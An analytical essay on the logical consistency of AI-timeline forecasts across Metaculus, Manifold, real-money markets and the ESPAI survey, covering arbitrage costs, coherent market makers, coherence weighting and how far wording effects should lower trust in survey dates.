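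The criteria don't fully support this. Both questions require a single system to meet four conditions. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* uses an earlier wording of the conditions for weakly general AI. The play-money market Manifold copied an older version of the other list of conditions into its own *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

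| Weakly general AI | Closest condition for general AI | Does the second guarantee the first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliably pass a Turing test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Almost certainly |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | None, though Turing test judges could ask such questions | Very probably |
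| Reach the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large exam dataset, and 90% on average | No |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None; the system must assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | No |

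The SAT condition fails because it limits training data. The exam dataset includes high-school mathematics, so a general AI would presumably do well on the SAT, but the limit would disqualify a model that had studied hundreds of old SAT papers. The video game condition has no counterpart, so a robot could assemble a model Ferrari and still be slow to learn a platform game.

Developers can also settle either question with a credible statement that their system meets the criteria. A company might announce that its system meets the criteria for general AI before anyone has tried it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Expecting general AI first would therefore be odd but not incoherent.

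### Dates that moved in opposite directions

The order has held in each of these snapshots of the community medians:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | 5.2 years |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.1 years |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

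Between October 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved ten months later, while the date for general AI moved eight months earlier. The same news can move the two dates in opposite directions without breaking the ordering constraint, because the constraint applies only to their order and not to how the gap between them changes.

Suppose the only remaining requirement for weakly general AI is a proper Turing test, which someone has yet to organize, and general AI requires both that test and better robots. If the test slips from 2027 to 2028 and the better robots arrive in 2032 instead of 2033, the two dates move towards each other.

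The passing of time can have a similar effect. In late October 2025, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by April 2026, 50% by September 2027 and 75% by May 2031. Once April 2026 had passed without such a system, a forecaster who had learned nothing else would rule out the earliest 25% of outcomes. Her new median would be the date by which the October forecast gave a 62.5% chance of arrival, around 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was earlier, so forecasters had probably also seen encouraging news. For general AI, the 25% date was October 2028. Little of its probability had been ruled out by July, and the same news could move its median earlier.

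Since the community median favours recent forecasts, part of the movement may also only reflect who had updated lately.

By 26 October 2026, both Metaculus forecasts were earlier than in July, by about one year for weakly general AI and two for general AI. The lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. A past date was possible because the question resolves to the day on which developers first publicly described a qualifying system, even if the judges accept it much later. The forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that such a description had already appeared.

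### From weakly general AI to superintelligence

In another question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asks how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence. The question defines superintelligence as an AI that can do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, or can learn to within a week. It may design other machines to do the physical work. Such an AI could answer the exam questions and get the model car built, so superintelligence practically entails general AI.

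The median delay has shortened from 42.2 months in November 2024, when casens had 283 forecasters, to 28.1 months in October 2026. Adding 28.1 months to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI would seem to put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the November 2030 median for general AI.

In general, though, the median of a sum is not the sum of the medians. The forecasts of the delay are very lopsided, with the middle half ranging from 8 to 117 months. In July 2025, the Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) showed a 12.1% chance that the delay would exceed 600 months. A long delay can push superintelligence back by decades, while a short one can bring it forward by only about two years.

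A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Fit a lognormal curve, a standard choice for lopsided quantities, to the published quartiles of each forecast, and consider two extreme assumptions:

| Chance of superintelligence by the median date for general AI | October 2025 forecasts | October 2026 forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The delay has nothing to do with the date of weakly general AI | About 51% | About 44% |
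| The later weakly general AI arrives, the longer the delay | About 60% | About 55% |

By definition, general AI has a 50% chance of arriving by its median date, so any figure above 50% breaks the order. In the second row the link is perfect, and in that special case the medians add.

The truth is probably between the rows, because whatever slows AI research before the first milestone is likely to slow it afterwards. In that case, the order could be right or wrong on the October 2026 forecasts, and was probably wrong on the October 2025 forecasts, by up to ten percentage points. Even equal probabilities would be strange, given how much more superintelligence requires. One likely cause is that about 330 people had forecast the delay, compared with about 1,800 for general AI, and the site doesn't require anyone to combine the numbers.

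casens's page also shows a forecast for a superintelligent "oracle", presumably a system that only has to answer questions. A superintelligence that can do everything should be able to do that too. In late October 2025 the oracle had the shorter median delay, 22.4 months against about 33, as it should. But its upper quartile was 159 months, while the upper quartile for full superintelligence was 135. The less demanding milestone was ahead at even odds and two years behind at 75%.

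Other linked questions on Metaculus are in a sensible order. General AI requires passing an adversarial Turing test. In October 2025, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022) had a median of May 2029, four years before the median for general AI. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) had a community forecast of 96% in November 2025. Its test compares a machine with graduate students on exam questions and doesn't require a robot. The forecast probability of general AI didn't reach 75% until 2045, so this order also looks right, although neither milestone strictly entails the other.

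These forecasters do well when they can compare two dates at a glance, but worse when the comparison requires arithmetic or concerns the far end of a curve.

### Violations on Manifold

Manifold users trade with a play currency called mana. In early 2025, prices on the site's markets implied a 14% chance of AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. These prices are in the right order, because AGI that arrives before one deadline also arrives before every later one. For *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a system counted only if its developers created it and announced it publicly before 1 January 2026. By April 2025 the market's price had fallen to 5%.

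A smaller market did violate the order. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* pays out if a superintelligence appears within six months of the first AGI, or is itself the first AGI. A superintelligence must also directly cause "significant and disruptive social, political, or environmental change" within the same six months. The prices were:

| Answer | 2 March 2025 | 1 February 2026 |
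| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Before 2026 | 6% | 1.2% |
| Before 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| Before 2030 | 42% | 20% |
| After 2030, or never | 76% | 84% |

In February 2026, after both deadlines had passed, "before 2025" was priced a tenth of a point higher than "before 2026", although the first entails the second. Traders had marked down "before 2026" as 2025 ran out, but the price of "before 2025" was the same as eleven months earlier and appears to have been stale.

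The last two rows contain a bigger mistake. A take-off can't happen both before 2030 and after it, so those prices should add up to no more than 100%. In March 2025 they added up to 118% on Manifold. A trader could have bet against both answers for 24 and 58 mana, a total of 82, and been sure of getting at least 100 back. Only 16 people had traded in the market by then. Traders could see both answers in one short list, but that evidently wasn't enough to keep the prices consistent.

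Two other Manifold markets reverse the logical order by a much wider margin. The general AI market copies the Metaculus criteria, which include passing an adversarial Turing test, and had an expected year of 2036 in April 2026. Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI capable of passing "a high quality, adversarial Turing test" exists. Three weeks later, the expected year for this single criterion was 2046, ten years later than for the full set.

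This is the largest candidate violation among the market prices, but the two markets don't specify the same test, and their prices are from different days. In March 2026 Manifold's date for the Turing test was still 2036, which would have made the two markets' dates almost the same. A ten-year jump in two months suggests a disturbance in that market more than a considered change in traders' opinions. The general AI market had 23 traders, compared with about 1,100 for the Turing test. On the day the Turing test stood at 2046, Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* also gave a 74% chance that a machine would match graduate students in a two-hour exam within four years.

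Even forecasts of the same event can differ. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a particular Turing test by 2029. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave this an 85% chance in September 2025. Two months later, two separate markets listed on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* had it at 52% and 55%. Traders could have profited by closing the three-point gap between the Manifold markets, but not the 30-point gap between the platforms, because nobody can trade against a Metaculus forecast.

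### Real money and company announcements

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet real money. In early 2025, contracts on whether OpenAI would announce that year that it had created AGI traded at 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi. If both exchanges resolved the contract the same way, a trader could have bought "yes" on Kalshi and "no" on Polymarket for a total of 97 cents and been certain to receive a dollar. These prices don't violate the logical order of milestones, but they hardly test it, because both are for the same event.

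Both were higher than Manifold's 14% for AGI itself by the same deadline. These forecasts are consistent, because a company can announce AGI without having it. OpenAI would have had mixed motives, because an announcement attracts attention, but its contract with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI. A company can also have AGI without announcing it, so a market on what a company says is a poor substitute for one on what its system can do.

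### What it costs to punish a violation

In theory, money should enforce the order, because every violation offers a certain profit. Suppose A entails B, and both contracts expire in five years. A costs 30 cents and B costs 22, so the more demanding milestone has the higher price. A trader buys "yes" on B for 22 cents and "no" on A for 70, which is 92 cents in all:

| Outcome | "Yes" on B pays | "No" on A pays | Total |
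| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both arrive | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Only B arrives | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Neither arrives | $0 | $1 | $1 |

She gets back at least a dollar, so she makes at least 8 cents. But she may have to wait five years, and 8 cents on 92 over five years is about 1.7% a year. If she pays a cent more for each contract because few people are selling, the return drops to about 1.2% a year, still before fees.

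If a savings account pays 4%, she does better to keep her money there than to trade on the violation. For the trade to be certain to match the account over five years, it can cost at most 1/1.04⁵ dollars, or about 82 cents, which requires a violation of about 18 points. The required violation is about 4 points over one year and 32 over ten.

At this rate, a market could reproduce the whole ESPAI gap. If contracts on HLMI and FAOL by 2047 had shown the 2023 survey's 30-point gap in 2026, and everyone agreed that HLMI entails FAOL, the trade would have cost 70 cents and guaranteed a dollar in 2047. The return is again about 1.7% a year.

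She might not have to wait so long. If other traders notice the mistake next month and move both contracts to 26 cents, her position will be worth a full dollar and she can sell it. With nested deadlines, she also gets money sooner if nothing has happened by the earlier deadline, because her bet against it pays out then. But selling early at a profit depends on other traders correcting the prices, which may not happen in a market with twenty traders.

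The table leaves out a fourth outcome, in which A arrives without B and she loses all 92 cents. Strict entailment rules this out, but someone trading on HLMI and FAOL would be betting on how the exchange interprets "task".

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* (January 2024) points out that markets can't reward a correct forecast of an event that prevents the payout, and that many people believe human-level AI might lead to human extinction. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no reason to buy a contract on it, however likely they think it is. This lowers the price of superintelligence contracts more than the price of ordinary AGI contracts, which pushes the two prices into the right order. A correct order in these markets is therefore only weak evidence that the traders' beliefs are coherent.

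Manifold users can't withdraw mana, although they can direct its value to charity, so their reward for correcting a small error is mostly satisfaction. AI Impacts also found few bettors in the two Manifold markets it knew of on human-level AI.

Tournament organizers can also avoid the long wait by rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this method, called "reciprocal scoring", for its long-run questions. Participants can collect their rewards within months. But if the other forecasters have two milestones in the wrong order, participants earn the most by predicting that same wrong order.

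### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Traders do profit from violations where contracts expire soon and many people trade. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri, Kiffer and colleagues (2025) searched Polymarket's transaction records for trades that guaranteed a profit. They distinguish mispricing within a single market, where the prices of mutually exclusive outcomes don't add up to a dollar, from mispricing between logically linked markets. They estimate that traders made about $40 million in total from such trades.

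Nearly all of that came from single markets. Violations between separately worded questions, like the one between HLMI and FAOL, belong to the other category. Comparing every possible combination of outcomes across thousands of markets is unmanageable, so the team first narrowed the candidates by date and topic, then had experts check the links. Traders face the same search. Anyone can add up the prices on one page, but noticing that one market's rules contain another's takes reading and judgment.

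### Market makers that keep the order

An exchange can also make violations impossible. In many prediction markets, people trade with an automatic market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. The economist Robin Hanson (2003) described the best-known version in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*. If traders hold qᵢ shares that pay out in outcome i, the price of one more share is

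pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

where b controls how quickly prices react. The prices always add up to one dollar.

To keep the prices of A and B in logical order, the exchange runs one market on the three possible outcomes instead of a separate market for each milestone. Suppose "both arrive" costs 20 cents, "only B arrives" costs 10 cents and "neither arrives" costs 70 cents. A contract on A is a share in the first outcome and costs 20 cents, while a contract on B is a share in each of the first two and costs 30 cents. B can never cost less than A because its price includes A's.

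Now a trader reads exciting news and buys A until it reaches 40 cents. The prices of the other two outcomes fall in proportion, "only B" to 7.5 cents and "neither" to 52.5. The price of B rises to 47.5 cents, although nobody has bought it. With separate markets, B would have stayed at 30 cents, below A, until someone found it worthwhile to correct the price.

Somebody has to fund the market maker, which can lose money to well-informed traders. For three outcomes that start at equal prices, it can lose at most b times the natural logarithm of 3, or about $110 if b is $100.

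The larger obstacle is the number of outcomes. Two linked milestones have three possible outcomes, but twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a million. Kroer, Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, avoid listing them all. Their program lets prices become slightly incoherent, then moves them to the nearest coherent set, much as Predd and colleagues repair incoherent forecasts. In a test on bets placed on a 2010 American college basketball tournament with 2⁶³ possible results, it made the prices more accurate.

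Basketball markets are easier to link than AI markets because nobody disputes that a team has to win its semi-final before it can win the final. An exchange that wanted to link HLMI and FAOL would first have to state which entails the other and publish a definition of "task" that settles the question.

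## How much a violated order should lower trust in a survey

If HLMI is priced above FAOL in a market, a trader can bet against the mistake, but a reader who finds the same reversal in a survey can only decide how much to trust the dates.

One response is to discard the forecasts. If AI Impacts gets a date 56 years later by asking about occupations instead of tasks, respondents may have no settled belief for the survey to measure, and a precise year such as 2042 looks more informative than it is. The case for discarding is strongest for the FAOL date. In 2023, respondents who were asked for probabilities gave them for at most 50 years ahead, up to 2073, but the combined curve didn't reach 50% until 2116. For that half of the group, the curve after 2073 is extrapolation, and the gamma distribution forces it towards 100% whatever the respondent thinks. The HLMI date of 2047 falls well within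 the years that AI Impacts asked about.

Another response is to keep the dates as a record of what researchers think, even if the dates are wrong. Researchers' expectations are worth knowing because they influence what researchers work on and what they tell governments. But the violation is a problem for this use of the survey too, because an answer that changes with the wording of the question is a poor record of anyone's opinion.

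The survey does reveal some coarser opinions. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Grace and colleagues report that 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot", although individual forecasts ranged from a few years to never. Researchers may well disagree more than many of them realize, and asking about occupations instead of tasks wouldn't change that.

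Grace and colleagues treat the dates as noisy evidence about the future. They list framing effects among the reasons to doubt the forecasts' accuracy, along with disagreement so wide that few respondents can be close to the truth. They also know of no unusual forecasting skill among AI researchers. Still, they point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate, and they consider AI researchers "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses". They would use the survey alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of forecasting specialists.

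Whether that defence works depends partly on an empirical question, which is whether people who contradict themselves also make worse forecasts.

### Coherence as a sign of accuracy

Forecasters whose answers are more logically consistent are generally more accurate too. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2017 that superforecasters, the most accurate 2% in a large geopolitical tournament, also did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence.

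Statisticians have used this link to improve group forecasts. They first replace contradictory probabilities with the nearest coherent set, then give more weight to the experts who needed less correction. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) traces the first step, called the coherent approximation principle, to a 2006 paper by Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi.

Suppose one respondent gives machines a 30% chance of being able to do a surgeon's job by 2043 and a 50% chance of being able to do all jobs by then. The nearest coherent pair is 40% and 40%, and the squared distance to it is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Another respondent gives 50% for the surgeon's job and 30% for all jobs, which is coherent, so the distance is zero. The analyst gives the second respondent more weight, then repairs any contradictions left in the group's forecast.

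*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) extended coherence weighting to experts who also skip some questions, and the weighting improved group forecasts about sports and the economy. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and Poor, 2011) reported a much larger test, with nearly half a million probability estimates by about 16,000 people for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Repairing the contradictions and weighting people by credibility produced significantly more accurate forecasts than repairing the contradictions and counting everyone equally. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski and colleagues, 2013) used each forecaster's answers to several related questions to set the weights for forecasts of single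 yes-or-no events.

Language models show a similar link between consistency and accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues used a program to generate logically related questions and put them to AI forecasters. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from the answers. For example, a trader could easily profit from a model that gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. These measures correlated with the models' accuracy once the outcomes were known. Consistency can be checked before then, which makes it useful in practice. But a model can pass the check with uninformative forecasts, such as 50% for a question and 50% for its opposite.

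These results are hard to apply to the gap between HLMI and FAOL. They show that, among people who answer the same questions, the less coherent tend to be less accurate, probably because carelessness and ignorance cause both faults. In ESPAI, the contradiction is between the answers of two randomly assigned groups, so we can't use it to identify careless respondents and give them less weight. The human studies also concern events that resolve fairly soon, and HLMI probably won't.

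AI Impacts could apply the method directly within the FAOL group, though, because everyone in it dated five individual jobs as well as all jobs. No one seems to have tried this, but if the coherent respondents gave clearly different FAOL dates from the rest, that would be a good reason to prefer theirs.

### How much of the error a contradiction accounts for

A coherent forecast can still be badly wrong, and the squared penalty from the theorem by Predd and colleagues shows by how much. If A entails B and a forecaster gives A a probability d higher than B's, moving both to their mean lowers the total penalty by at least

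d²/2

whatever happens. In 2048 the 2023 curves gave about 50% for HLMI and 18% for FAOL. If HLMI entails FAOL, d is 0.32 and the guaranteed improvement is about 0.05:

| By 2048 | ESPAI's pair, 50% and 18% | Repaired pair, 34% and 34% | A coherent optimist, 90% and 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both arrive | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Neither arrives | 0.28 | 0.23 | 1.62 |

The optimist never contradicts herself. If neither milestone arrives, her penalty is almost six times that of the contradictory pair, and if both arrive it is a small fraction of it. In both of these outcomes, the contradiction costs ESPAI's respondents only 0.05. Most of their penalty comes from the general level of the two probabilities, which the ordering constraint leaves open. (The repair gains more if FAOL arrives without HLMI.)

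The same thing happens with real forecasters. Superforecasters are better than most people at keeping probabilities consistent, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both they and subject experts underestimated AI's progress on three well-known tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

### The gap as an error bar

Instead of asking whether the survey passes or fails, one can use the gap to estimate how far wording moves its dates. In the fourth round, the waits were 18 years for HLMI and 74 for FAOL. Suppose both express one belief about when machines will be able to do all human work. The waits have kept a ratio of about four since 2022 while the gap in years shrank, so wording seems to multiply the wait and not to add a fixed number of years. The natural middle is then the geometric mean:

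√(18 × 74) ≈ 36 years

The middle date is around 2060, but wording alone makes the wait about half or twice as long. The same calculation for the 2023 round gives 47 years, or 2070, close to the 2073 that Adamczewski got by pooling the answers.

The range widens if it also includes the effect of whether the survey asks for probabilities or for years. For HLMI in 2023, that choice made a difference of a factor of two, or about 1.4 on either side of the middle. If the effect is as large for FAOL, hasn't changed since 2023, and pushes in the same direction as the other effect, the wait could be anywhere from 13 to 105 years.

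The range between the two dates is not a confidence interval, because it comes from two questions that AI Impacts happened to ask, and a third might give a date outside it. The range also leaves out each respondent's own uncertainty and the chance that researchers as a group are wrong. If "every task" and "all occupations" mean different things to the respondents, the two dates are forecasts of different milestones, and the range between them doesn't measure uncertainty about a single forecast.

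Between the last two rounds, the HLMI date moved from 2047 to 2042. The error bar is eleven times as long as that change, so anyone reporting that AI is now five years closer would be describing a change much smaller than the effect of asking about occupations.

### How much weight is left

How far the violation should lower trust depends on how much error one already expected. Suppose a reader has her own estimate of the wait and wants to combine it with the survey's. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the best weight for the survey is

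w = a² / (a² + s² + v²)

Here a, s and v are the logarithms of three factors: how far her own estimate might be off, how far the survey might be off for reasons other than wording, and how far wording moves it. Say her own estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Wording adds a factor of two:

| Other errors in the survey | Weight without the wording error | Weight with it |
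| --- | --- | --- |
| Factor of 1.5 | 88% | 65% |
| Factor of 3 | 50% | 42% |
| Factor of 5 | 32% | 28% |

A reader who thought the survey was precise has to cut its weight by about a quarter, while one who already thought researchers could be wrong by a factor of five hardly has to change it. In the middle row, a reader who estimates a wait of 10 years and combines that with the survey's 36 gets 19 years if she ignores the wording error and 17 if she accounts for it.

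The factors in the table are invented, and someone could defend quite different ones. But discarding the survey would be justified only if the wording error were far larger than a factor of two or the reader were very sure of her own estimate. People often start forecasting human-level AI with no idea when it will arrive, and even a poor survey gives them some information.

### Trends under the same wording

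If wording multiplies every respondent's wait by the same factor in each round, the proportional change in the wait between rounds would be accurate even if the wait itself isn't, because the factor cancels.

One check is whether both questions show the same change. Since 2022, the two waits have fallen by similar proportions in each round. Grace and colleagues report that the forecast dates for 32 single tasks moved one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, although 11 of them moved later. The surveys were fourteen months apart, so the average wait for these tasks also fell, by a little over two years, which is at least a fifth for a task less than ten years away.

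The 2023 change also exceeded the effect of the year wording. The half of respondents who give later dates put HLMI 34 years away, still sooner than the 37 years both halves together gave in 2022.

Sampling error can't easily explain the latest five-year move either. If the same share of people answered the HLMI question as in 2023, about 975 answered it in the fourth round, and the standard error of the change is at most about one year. So the survey can detect a five-year change of opinion even though the forecast date itself is uncertain by decades.

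Trends also have weaknesses. From 2016 to 2022, the predicted wait for HLMI got shorter while the predicted wait for FAOL got longer, so identical wording didn't produce a common trend in those small samples. The set of people who reply can also change between rounds. Grace and colleagues found that inviting authors from four more publication venues in 2023 had no notable effect on opinion, but the response rate has since fallen. People can also come to interpret the same words differently. After ChatGPT, a researcher who reads "every task" may think of tasks one can give to a chatbot, which would bring her HLMI forecast closer without any change in what she expects of machines.

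Portfolio points out that the answers behind the latest trend were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't show how researchers reacted to the progress of 2025 and 2026.

### The record so far

Several ESPAI tasks have already arrived, or may have, long before the dates that researchers gave:

| Task | Survey | Even odds | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
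| Poker | 2022 | 2027 | A program had already done it in 2019 |
| Five tasks that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT | 2022 | 4 to 10 years away | ChatGPT came out three months after the survey |
| Researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper | 2023 | 2042 | An AI-written paper has passed peer review at a workshop |
| Solving a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | OpenAI has claimed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations |

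The last two rows are not settled. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a workshop paper. The workshop was at a leading conference, but workshops usually accept weaker papers than the main conference, so the system's paper may fall short of "high-quality". The 2026 paper also reports that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

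OpenAI announced its claim about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026, and the proof was still unverified in early October. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October, but their release doesn't establish that they are right. The survey gives the Millennium problems only as an example, so a proof of another long-standing conjecture might also count.

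If the claim holds up, researchers' forecast for this task was 24 years too late. Other experts would have been less surprised. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, on whether AI will solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The top quartile of experts gave this 81%, and the bottom quartile 30%.

The table may make researchers look worse than they are, because in 2026 a forecast for 2040 can already have proved too late but not too early. A fair test would include every task and count how many have arrived. For example, if the 2023 curves gave 39 tasks an average chance of 30% (an invented figure) of arriving by the end of 2026, one should expect about 12 by then, and 25 would suggest that the dates were too late. Even then, the tasks are not independent. One product accounts for five of the early arrivals,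 so they are closer to one surprise than to five.

### Forecasts with deadlines that have passed

Forecasts for a fixed year avoid this problem, because they can miss in either direction. Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and the forecasting newsletter AI Digest, scored 421 people who had forecast how AI would do in 2025:

| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
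| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
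| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(For the first three benchmarks, the starting score includes OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was being prepared or answered.)

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They expected about half the companies' actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Their forecasts had no general bias towards slow progress.

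But these were not typical ESPAI respondents. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, under the same definition that ESPAI uses. Epoch found no significant difference in accuracy between the people who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. So even a good one-year record doesn't show whose HLMI date to trust. People who expect the same test scores next year can still give HLMI dates decades apart, because they disagree about how much the tests have to do with replacing workers.

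LEAP's experts are a better comparison, and they did worse. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

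The test set in that example had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. A commenter on the institute's post adds that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence that they were off by nearly five years. The institute's earlier finding about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY is stronger evidence because it covers three separate tests.

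### Late dates and reversed dates

An error in the order of milestones and a general bias towards late dates are independent faults, so correcting one doesn't correct the other. If all ESPAI waits are twice as long as they should be, halving them gives 9 years for HLMI and 37 for FAOL, and the ratio is still about four. Averaging the two dates repairs the order but doesn't remove the bias, since the average of two late dates is late.

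The mathematics task shows that an error in order can be much smaller than an error in date. Researchers dated the task three years after HLMI, which looks like an ordering violation but may not be one. If OpenAI's proof is correct, their date was 24 years too late. Correcting the order in 2023 by moving the task to 2047 would have removed only an eighth of that error.

Changes in the HLMI date also hint at bias. People who make the best use of what they know shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds, because if they could, they would change them now. ESPAI's date has moved earlier in every round since the first. Three moves in the same direction happen by chance one time in four, so this alone is weak evidence. But the date moved earlier even though years that pass without HLMI should by themselves push it later, as they can on Metaculus.

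The evidence therefore suggests that the forecast dates are somewhat late for well-defined tasks and tests. It is much less certain that the dates for HLMI and FAOL are late by a similar proportion, because both depend on the last and hardest work, which no test score measures. Accepting this bias is a reason to move the whole error bar earlier while keeping it wide.

### Claims that hold under either wording

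A practical way to use the survey is to look for claims that don't depend on which question was asked. In 2023, the lowest average was 12%, from people asked for the probability of FAOL within 20 years. For HLMI over the same period, people asked for probabilities gave 35%, and those asked for years had passed 50% by then. Each of these groups, on average, gave at least a 12% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2043. A government can use that number to decide whether the possibility deserves any preparation without settling what a task is, but it can't learn from ESPAI whether the chance is nearer 12% or 50%.

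Comparisons within one group are also fairly safe. The same people, given the same instructions, expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers well before surgeons, and the dispute over HLMI and FAOL is no reason to doubt that they believed this.

The gap between 2042 and 2098 is the riskiest result to interpret. No respondent was asked how long machines would beat people at every task without being able to do every job, and many might say that such a period couldn't happen at all. The 56 years are therefore not a forecast of how long it would last.
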